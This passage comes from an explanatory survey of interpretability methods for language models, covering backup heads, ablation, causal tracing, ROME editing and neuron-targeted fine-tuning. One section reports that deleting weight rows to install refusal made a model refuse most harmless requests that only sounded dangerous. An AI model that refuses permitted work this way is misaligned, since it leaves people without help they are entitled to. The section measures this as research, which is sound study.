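In the two-unit example with A as the known set, B scores 1 − 0 = 1 if either unit is enough. A unit scores zero if it does nothing or is equally important in both conditions, so the method picks out units whose importance grows. The effect is the change in the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, weighted toward the likely ones, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer.

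When a known backup and another head are picked at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best score that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The result also depended on which heads were missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for groups whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. When they used the 16 closest matches as the known set, the method found the backups no better than guessing.

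Outside this well-studied task, the evidence is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on several kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads filled gaps in an explanation of the model's behaviour better than random heads did, but they beat a stronger control, heads with a similar role, in only five. All of the units tested were attention heads, so it is unclear how well the method would find backup neurons.

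### Did the backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating units follow the same rule before and after an ablation, rather than switching on in response to it.

The main experiments intervene on feed-forward neurons in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models were asked whether short statements were true, and the statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

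Instead of deleting these main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their activity in steps. They describe each step by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activity, at λ = −1 it has its activity on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. For each later unit, they measured how much it contributed to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

contribution(λ) = c + γλ

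A unit that switches on only after a failure would stay level and then jump, while one that always responds in proportion to the main neuron would follow the line. For example, if c is −0.2 and γ is −0.8, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model and −0.2 at λ = 0. A researcher who compared only those two points would measure 0.8 of apparent repair, even though the unit's response to the main neuron hasn't changed. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a counterweight.

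The researchers tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Forty-nine of the 68 were feed-forward neurons. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsity.

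The dose scale also shows how misleading zero ablation can be. Suppose a main neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The halfway point is 4, so each unit of dose changes the activity by 1. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −4, far beyond the signal for "false". Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +4, which makes the correct signal four times as strong. Setting the neuron to its mean of 4 would remove the signal in both cases.

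Ahmad and colleagues then tried the naming task, using attention heads as their units, as Gong and colleagues did. They varied two of the three main name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they tested, including five of the known backups, followed a line with a negative slope. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest backup.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they sound. In Gong and colleagues' figures, the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so as a group they weren't dormant, and their contribution grew gradually as more main heads were removed. A proportional response would look like that, but it can still be real compensation. The backups contribute to the right name, they contribute more when the main heads are gone, and the answer gets worse if they can't. For these heads, it's fair to say that part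 of the behaviour is elsewhere.

"Repair" is a poor description of what many of the neurons did in the true-or-false task. They opposed the right answer in the intact model, and the ablation mainly weakened that opposition. Some did start to support the answer, but only at doses that gave the main neuron an activity it never has on ordinary text.

The straight line is also limited evidence. The extra tests used doses between those used to fit it, so they make an abrupt switch unlikely but don't rule out every smooth curve. The responses levelled off beyond the natural range, and the main experiments cover only one task. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies used different interventions and measures.

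They do offer a possible way to find compensating units without ablation. They calculated, from the weights alone, how closely each later unit's reading vectors line up with what the main neuron writes. This predicted the ranking of the slopes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless unit in any measurement of one unit at a time in the intact model. The calculation from the weights is consistent with this proof because it measures the connection between two units.

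### Copying a unit in and taking it out

Even without self-repair, ablating a unit can lead to a different conclusion from patching in its activity from another prompt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the two methods depend on different quantities.

Suppose that a model chooses between two options by whether a score is positive or negative, and that unit i adds βᵢaᵢ(x) to the score on prompt x. The score is positive on prompt P and negative on prompt Q. Then, on prompt Q,

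change from patching in unit i's activity from P = βᵢ (aᵢ(P) − aᵢ(Q))

change from ablating unit i = −βᵢ aᵢ(Q)

Patching therefore measures how much a unit differs between the two prompts, while ablation measures how much it adds on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Khemais gives an example that works for any number of units from two up. With three units, each adds 1 to the score on P and −0.5 on Q, and the rest of the model adds 0.5 on both. The total score is 3.5 on P and −1 on Q.

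| Change made on prompt Q | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Unchanged |
| One unit patched from P | 0.5 | Flips |
| One unit zeroed | −0.5 | Unchanged |
| All three units zeroed | 0.5 | Flips |

Patching any one of the units is enough to flip the decision, but zeroing any one of them isn't. This resembles self-repair but isn't, because no unit has reacted to the loss of another. Conversely, patching a unit that adds 5 on both prompts has no effect, but zeroing it has a large one.

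The theorem assumes a simplified model in which each unit writes along a fixed direction, as a feed-forward neuron does. It also assumes that the decision depends on a plain weighted sum and that removing one unit leaves the others unchanged. Self-repair violates the last assumption. So does the ordinary structure of a transformer, because an attention head's output is part of the input to the feed-forward block in the same layer.

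Khemais checked the predictions on small transformers trained to look up values in a list, which are far simpler than language models. In one, patching the output of the first feed-forward block flipped 85% of the answers, but removing the corresponding directions from the weights left 57% of answers correct. Across 39 ablations of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the formulas predicted the edited model's answers less accurately the more the ablation disturbed the remaining units.

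### Why not remove every combination?

Joint ablation can reveal units that matter only when others are missing, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. There are about nine quadrillion ways to choose eleven heads, the number of main and backup name movers combined. The model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons make about 679 million pairs.

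Gong and colleagues avoid this by fixing the known set. They need two runs for each candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 remaining heads. But the researcher has to know where to start, and the starting set has to be large enough. If any one of three units, A, B and C, is enough to produce the behaviour, removing A and then testing B shows no effect, because C still produces it.

Random knockouts don't easily solve the problem either. In the method of Bair and colleagues, each trial removes about 2% of the attention heads, so a particular pair is removed together in about one trial in 2,500. In 100 trials, the chance that this happens at least once is about 4%. The method also assumes that the effects of single heads add up, which is false when either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour.

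Another option is to remove units one after another and recompute the importance of the rest each time, as Pochinkov and Schoots did with neurons. This can uncover a backup once the unit it replaces is gone. However, McGrath and colleagues point out that every later ranking comes from a model that has already changed. A unit's importance in the damaged model may be poor evidence of what it did in the intact one.

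Removing more units can reverse the effect. In one of Khemais's small models, the same question could appear in two formats. Removing one attention head made the model give a particular wrong answer to 93% of questions in the first format, while it still answered 96% of those in the second format correctly. When Khemais also removed the feed-forward block in the same layer, the model answered almost all questions in the first format correctly and gave the corresponding wrong answer to 98% of those in the second.

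A complementary test starts from a heavily ablated model and restores one unit at a time. If either of two units is enough to produce the output, restoring just one brings the whole output back, so this test finds units that single ablations miss. Single ablations easily find pairs in which both units are required, which the restoration test misses because restoring one unit does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of test. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, but the restored unit has to work in a model where almost everything else is abnormal.

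## If an edit at one place works, is the behaviour stored there?

A successful edit shows that a change at that place can alter the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is stored there, since changes at other places may work just as well. In the experiments that compared locations, edits succeeded about as often where a fact or trait didn't seem to be stored as where it did.

This question matters for ablation studies because researchers often test whether a behaviour is stored in a particular place by editing that place. Dai and colleagues, for example, supported their claim that certain neurons are tied to particular facts partly by showing that the model's answers changed when they changed those neurons.

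### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method called causal tracing, which damages the input and then repairs one internal state at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle", the model runs three times:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every internal state.
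2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one state, s, to its value from the clean run.

The effect of the state is the part of the probability that comes back:

effect(s) = P("Seattle" with noise and s restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

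Unlike ablation, tracing measures how much one intact state can recover when the input is damaged.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve the subject's properties as the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

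### Writing a new fact into one layer

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests this account with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a single feed-forward layer so that it gives a new output for one subject. The layer's output is Wk, where W is the matrix whose columns are the vectors vᵢ that the layer's neurons write, and k is the list of the neurons' activities.

Suppose the goal is to make the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle. The researchers first average the neurons' activities at the last token of the name over 50 short random contexts, which gives k\*. They then use gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes "Paris" likely and leaves the model's other ideas about the Space Needle mostly unchanged. Finally, they replace W with

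W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which activities tend to occur together on Wikipedia text, and its inverse directs the change toward unusual combinations, so the edit affects other subjects less.

In the three-neuron layer used earlier, the input (1, 1) produces the activities (2, 1, 0) and the output (3, 1). If we ignore C and set v\* to (1, 1), ROME changes v₁ from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0) and v₂ from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1), and the output becomes (1, 1). The edit stays within one layer, but it changes what every active neuron in that layer adds to the output.

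ROME worked well when Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The new answer became more likely than the true one for all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also made the new answer more likely for every edited prompt, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. The neuron edit that Dai and colleagues had used on BERT hardly worked here, making the new answer more likely in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

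Meng and colleagues then ran ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, the edits generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But both results are averages over many facts, and they could agree even if tracing effects and editing success peak in the middle layers for unrelated reasons.

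### Do tracing and editing agree on individual facts?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit to a given fact works best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. It should if the edit works by replacing a stored fact.

The experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact and layer, the tracing effect was the share of the probability removed by noise that came back when the layer's output was restored. In one example, noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.923 to 0.001, a loss of 0.922. If restoring a layer's output raised it to 0.401, the effect would be 0.400 / 0.922, or 43%. In practice, the experiment restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.

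They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as

rewrite score = (p after editing − p before editing) / (1 − p before editing)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked very slightly worse on facts that tracing located in that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and the related method MEMIT usually edit, but edits within that range still changed those facts.

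In an analysis across all layers, Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The first of those numbers is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the variance comes from edits failing at the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Almost every edit at those layers succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

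The results on rephrased prompts answer this objection fairly well. Success varied much more on those prompts, and the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added only 2.4 percentage points.

### Five versions of the task

Inserting a false fact isn't quite the reverse of finding a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some of which resemble tracing more closely. They also tested MEMIT, which spreads its change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five neighbouring layers. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

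| Goal of the edit | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Restore the answer the model gave under noise | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Erase the true answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Make the model give the true answer under noise | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

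Tracing helped most in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and also tries to restore the true answer. The relationship was positive and statistically significant but small. When five layers were fine-tuned, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because the tasks that matched tracing in other respects showed no similar gain. This edit isn't useful in practice, because it makes the model answer correctly about a subject it can't identify.

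Tracing added at most 0.3 points when the task was to erase the true answer, even though this is the task closest to the purpose of ablation and knowing where a fact was stored should help with it.

These experiments test causal tracing, not neuron ablation, but in an appendix Hase and colleagues repeated the first task with a form of ablation instead. They set the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much the right answer's probability fell. The size of the drop didn't predict where ROME would succeed either. But five layers are a very coarse unit, and neurons that a selector picks for a particular fact might predict success better.

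### Could both methods be right?

Hase and colleagues think tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which is a separate question from where a change would best alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than elsewhere. If they are right about what tracing finds, a successful edit doesn't support a claim based on tracing, and a failed edit wouldn't refute it.

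To test whether facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the stored fact, Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result hardly changed. The choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

A better defence of Meng and colleagues is their own conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. ROME would then succeed at a middle layer whether or not the original fact was there, much as Hase and colleagues found. But a successful edit in a layer would then no longer be evidence that the layer had held the fact, which undermines the argument from the layer-by-layer edits. The conjecture also doesn't explain ROME's high scores outside the middle layers.

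Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers add. They find this surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study as evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. Meng and colleagues had cited what appears to be the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that changing the order makes little difference.

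All of this evidence comes from tests of two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, on short English prompts about simple facts. Both models are small by current standards.

### Waking a dormant route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes in more detail how an edit can succeed where nothing relevant is stored. Its argument starts from a kind of activation patching that copies, from one prompt to another, only the part of a layer's activity that lies along a chosen direction.

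Imagine a feed-forward layer with two neurons, D and M. Neuron D responds differently to prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but the vector it writes is zero. Neuron M would push the output toward "Paris", but it is inactive on both prompts. The layer therefore contributes nothing to either answer, and the model gets both from another layer.

A researcher now copies activity from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt along the direction (1, 1), which weights the two neurons equally.

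| Prompt | Activity of D | Activity of M | Push toward "Paris" from this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum, after patching | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two prompts differ by 2 in D and not at all in M. Patching along the diagonal splits this difference equally, adding 1 to each neuron. This activates M, which moves the model toward "Paris" as if the layer normally supplied the fact. The patch needs both neurons, because only D differs between the prompts and only M affects the output.

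This can happen in many ways in real layers, because a feed-forward layer usually has several times as many neurons as its output has dimensions. Many combinations of neuron activity therefore cancel out completely in the output, and these can take the place of D. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME's. So an edit can work by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the edited weights contained the fact.

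This explains well how ROME could succeed in the wrong layer, but it doesn't show that most successful edits work this way. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that does carry information about the positions of names. They used further experiments to establish its role, because a successful patch alone wouldn't have been enough.

### The best possible edit at a random place

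A fair comparison between two locations needs a good edit at each. An edit designed for one location may work badly at another only because it doesn't suit that location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how misleading such a comparison can be.

They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. They started from an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each head and picks the 16 heads whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones. For each of these heads, the method computes the average difference in activity between true and false answers, then adds a multiple of that difference to the head's activity while the model writes.

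The evidence for localisation looked strong at first. Editing the 16 selected heads made the answers more truthful, while editing 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect on them. Wang and Veitch repeated the random draw 16 times, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

However, the method uses the same activity to choose the heads and to build the edit. At a head where true and false answers produce similar activity, the average difference is mostly noise, so the edit is poor.

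Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They used pairs of true and false answers and a relative of DPO. With P and N defined as they were for DPO, so that P measures how much likelier the true answer has become and N the false one, training brings log P − log N close to a fixed target. For each layer, let o be the combined output of its heads and W the matrix through which that output enters the residual stream. The edit adds

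(a · o) W b

Training sets the vectors a and b. The entries of b are zero except at the chosen heads, so the edit can write only where those heads write. The product a · o controls how strongly the edit acts on each input.

With these edits, the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. But the 16 random heads, which had seemed useless before, often did just as well, so the selected heads' success is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

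Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Edits at five of these heads worked as well as training the full set of matrices, and none of the five heads had scored well with the probe. If that proportion held across the model, there would be roughly 200 such heads.

The edits are a little less local than they sound, because Wang and Veitch restrict only b to the chosen heads. The vector a can draw on all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one head can depend on information from the other 31. Location also made some difference, since edits at 19 of the 24 single heads didn't work as well.

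The heads chosen by the probe did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. These heads may have some connection to what the model represents as true, but Wang and Veitch warn that the advantage isn't rigorous evidence either.

They also didn't ablate any heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on the 16 selected heads to answer truthfully. It does show that comparing selected units with random ones isn't enough to establish where a behaviour is stored when the edit was designed for the selected units. Anyone hoping to monitor truthfulness by watching those 16 heads would need much more evidence, because a change almost anywhere else could make the model less truthful without passing through them.

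### Stable rankings that are wrong

An ablation can also be the edit that produces a behaviour. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used deletion this way in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, after checking how well different selectors work on ordinary text.

Their unit is a row of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output. Setting a row to zero sometimes amounts to ablating a neuron, because in the gated feed-forward layers of these models, zeroing either of a neuron's two reading vectors switches the neuron off.

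A good selector should give low ranks to rows that the model can do without. Eswar and colleagues therefore removed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows from Llama 3.1 8B and measured perplexity, which was 10.6 in the intact model. They also computed each ranking from 8 texts and again from 128 to see how much it changed. Researchers often treat stability as a sign that a ranking is reliable.

| Selector | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after removal |
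|---|---|---|
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activity | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| The last two combined | 0.945 | 66 |

(Relevance propagation passes a signal backwards through the layers, as one of Li and Subramani's selectors did.)

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. They consistently placed essential rows among the dispensable ones, and removing those rows made the model unusable. A ranking by mean activity, for example, hardly depends on which texts the researcher uses, so it is stable whether or not it is right. Even with the best ranking, removing the rows it placed lowest raised the model's perplexity to about six times its original value, so those rows were dispensable only in a relative sense.

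### How deletion can add a behaviour

When a chat model receives a harmful request, some of its components make refusal more likely and others make compliance more likely. If the second group has the stronger effect, the model complies. Deleting enough of that group makes the model refuse, although nobody has added anything to it.

Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that favoured compliance on harmful requests more than on matched harmless ones, and avoided rows that mattered for ordinary text. They chose the rows using 64 pairs of requests and tested the edited model on 500 new harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, and did this three times.

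The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with relevance propagation. The arithmetic column gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, which was 51% before editing. The last column comes from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The unedited model refused about 30% of them.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refused, selected rows | Refused, matched random rows | Arithmetic (points) | Harmless requests refused |
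|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | −21.8 | 78% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | −32.2 | 88% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | −28.3 | 68% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | −51.0 | 62% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | −51.0 | 68% |

The choice of rows matters, since editing random rows in the same layers didn't have the same effect. But the 54-point gap between the two columns overstates what the edit added, because the unedited model already refused 48.8% of the hate requests. The edit raised refusals by about 33 points.

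The controls for medical and legal requests are less informative because removing 10% of the rows at random probably breaks the model so badly that it can't write a recognisable refusal. Even removing the selected rows at that scale raised perplexity to between 40 and 50 and reduced the arithmetic score to zero.

The side effects were large for hate and crime too. The edited model lost two-fifths or more of its accuracy on arithmetic, and it refused most of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It almost never refused the plainly harmless requests used as matched pairs, so a study that tested only those would have missed the excess refusals. Deleting 0.5% to 1% of rows at random, without matching by layer, damaged arithmetic even more, so some of the loss may come from removing thousands of rows of any kind.

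It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a refusal. The selection relied on the opening words of typical refusals, and the classifier that judged the answers is sensitive to similar wording, so a model that had learned only to open its answers that way might be counted as refusing. The edits also worked on a separate benchmark with different categories of harm, which makes this less likely, but Eswar and colleagues still recommend a more varied judge.

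### Different sets that both work

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but they selected mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of each ranking for every model and type of request. The rows on both lists made up only 3% to 6% of all rows on either list, compared with about 0.5% for two unrelated lists. Because the lists are equally long, each shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other.

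Many different deletions can have the same effect. Suppose that ten rows each subtract 1 from a score in favour of refusing, and the rest of the model adds 7.5. The total is −2.5, so the model complies. Deleting any three of the ten rows raises the score to 0.5, so the model refuses. There are 120 ways to choose the three rows, and two choices can have no row in common, so no single row has to be deleted to produce the refusal.

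All ten rows work against refusal, and the 7.5 from the rest of the model supports it, so refusal isn't stored in any of these rows. The same goes for the real experiment. Eswar and colleagues write that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace", but they deleted rows they had chosen for favouring compliance. The deletions give good evidence of where the opposition to refusal is, but much weaker evidence of where the model computes a refusal.

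The paper reports that the selected rows are sufficient to install refusal and that matched random rows are not, but it explicitly does not claim that any set is necessary or unique. Which selection method worked better also depended on the model. Integrated gradients beat relevance propagation in 9 of 10 comparisons on two small Llama models, while the two methods split the wins on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, relevance propagation tended to select rows in late layers, and integrated gradients tended to select rows in early ones.

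The two lists may be less independent than the overlap suggests. For hate requests in Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of each ranking contains about 13,800 rows, and roughly 1,500 of them are on both lists, though the researchers actually deleted 2% of all rows with one method and 0.5% with the other. The shared rows could be responsible for much of the effect. Deleting only the rows that are on just one list would test this directly, but Eswar and colleagues report no such test for refusal.

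## Does knowing the location make fine-tuning better?

Knowing the location can make fine-tuning better, most clearly when the goal is to change a single fact. But part of the benefit that researchers credit to location comes from changing only a few weights. On some other tasks, fine-tuning randomly chosen parts of the model worked about as well as fine-tuning carefully chosen ones.

The combined method has two steps. A selector first ranks the neurons, as it would for ablation. Gradient descent then trains only the top-ranked neurons while all the other weights stay frozen. Each training step is

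θ ← θ − η M ⊙ (gradient of the loss)

where θ stands for the weights and η is the learning rate. The mask M is 1 for weights that belong to a selected neuron and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Fine-tuning only the located weights should have fewer side effects than ordinary fine-tuning, because most of the model can't change. It should also need less data, since a model with few adjustable weights has less room to memorise the quirks of a small training set.

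### Few weights or the right weights?

The three-neuron layer used earlier shows why these benefits are hard to attribute to location. The goal was to change the output for (1, 1) from (3, 1) to (1, 1), and neuron 1 caused most of the unwanted output. The table shows the effect of one gradient step on different neurons, with the same learning rate as before.

| Neurons trained | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (−1, 1) |
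|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 4) |
| All | (1.44, 0.6) | (1.08, 0) | (0.8, 4) |
| Neuron 1 only | (1.96, 1) | (1.08, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Neuron 2 only | (2.48, 0.6) | (2, 0) | (0.8, 4) |

Training all the neurons changes the output for both of the other inputs. Training either neuron alone changes only one of them, so this benefit comes from training fewer neurons and doesn't depend on which one. Choosing neuron 1 also gives faster progress on the first number and avoids damaging the second.

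Separating the two kinds of benefit takes three training runs. One trains all the weights, one trains the selected neurons, and one trains the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Then

benefit of changing few weights = (result with random neurons) − (result with all weights)

benefit of location = (result with selected neurons) − (result with random neurons)

The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones and ideally be about as active, because training on a prompt can hardly change a neuron that is nearly inactive on it. Any selection method that favours active neurons would beat a random set of inactive ones, even if it used no other information about the task.

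### Rewriting single facts

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, developed a method called FiNE that changes a fact by training about 20 neurons. To replace an answer such as "Tokyo", they first score each neuron at the last token of the prompt:

score(i) = aᵢ × (the amount that vᵢ adds to the score of "Tokyo")

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activity and vᵢ is the vector it writes. The score measures only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. If the old answer has several tokens, the researchers select neurons for each token.

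They then use gradient descent to find a vector to add to each vᵢ. The loss rewards the new answer, penalises changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt, and discourages the model from repeating the new answer. They don't edit the last few layers because doing so made the model's text much more repetitive.

In Llama 2 7B, this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME, which rewrites a whole feed-forward matrix. As a control, Pan and colleagues ran the same training on random neurons. The table shows results, in percentages, on a set of false facts built from Wikidata. The third column shows results when the new fact's subject is given a different name, and the last shows how often the model's other answers about that subject stayed the same.

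| Model and method | New answer given | Given under another name | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-J, random neurons | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-J, selected neurons | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, selected neurons | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
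| Llama 3 8B, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, selected neurons | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

Editing random neurons gives most of the protection of other facts that Pan and colleagues present as the main advantage of precise localisation. In Llama 2, FiNE improves on ROME by 43.5 points in the last column, and editing random neurons improves on it by 40.3. In GPT-J, random neurons do slightly better than selected ones, partly because more of the random-neuron edits fail, and a failed edit leaves other facts alone. Location helps more in carrying the new fact over to another name for the subject, where selected neurons do better than random ones by 11 to 30 points.

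Some of that remaining advantage may come from choosing the right layers rather than the right neurons. When Pan and colleagues restricted the selection to layer 5 of Llama 2, the figure for other names fell to 73.7%, almost the same as with random neurons. With layer 20 it was 87.3%. FiNE mostly selects neurons in the upper layers, so random neurons from those layers would have been a stricter control.

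The selected neurons also don't seem to each store one particular fact. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the highest-scoring neuron in GPT-J promotes tokens such as "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai", so it could help with any answer related to India.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, found something similar with a different way of selecting neurons. They adapted causal tracing to single neurons and added noise to the whole prompt instead of only the subject. About 1% of the neurons had a large effect, but facts of the same type shared many of them. In GPT-2 small, the most common neuron for a relation, such as a person's mother tongue, was selected for 99.4% of the facts with that relation.

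Training these neurons to change one person's mother tongue could therefore easily change everyone else's. To prevent this, TNF-DA builds a retain set from prompts that keep the relation but use random subjects, and penalises any change in the model's predictions on them. It trains both the reading and the writing vectors of the selected neurons, which are about 3,000 in GPT-2 XL, or 1% of its neurons.

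The next table gives percentages for 2,000 edits to facts from CounterFact. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so it falls sharply if any one of them is low.

| What was trained | New answer given | Given when rephrased | Similar facts preserved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 70.0 | 30.7 | 52.5 |
| Random 1% of neurons | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 | 52.7 |
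| Selected 1% of neurons | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 87.7 |
| Selected 1%, with a random retain set | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 77.4 |

Here fine-tuning random neurons did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so changing fewer weights seems to have hardly helped, while choosing the right neurons helped a lot. The first two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the ordinary fine-tuning apparently didn't use the extra prompts.

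Fine-tuning random neurons protected other facts with FiNE but not with TNF-DA, probably because FiNE changes far fewer neurons. Changing 20 neurons that rarely matter can't do much damage to a model with hundreds of thousands, but changing 3,000 can, especially if gradient descent has to alter them a lot to produce the new answer. In an example that Zhou and colleagues plot, the loss fell much more slowly with random neurons. Those neurons may have had less to do with the fact, or they may just have been less active on the prompt.

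The retain set also matters. With the same neurons, replacing its same-relation prompts with random ones lowered the preservation of similar facts from 79.4% to 56.9%. ROME, which trains no selected neurons, had a higher overall score (91.0) than TNF-DA.

### Neurons for a whole capability

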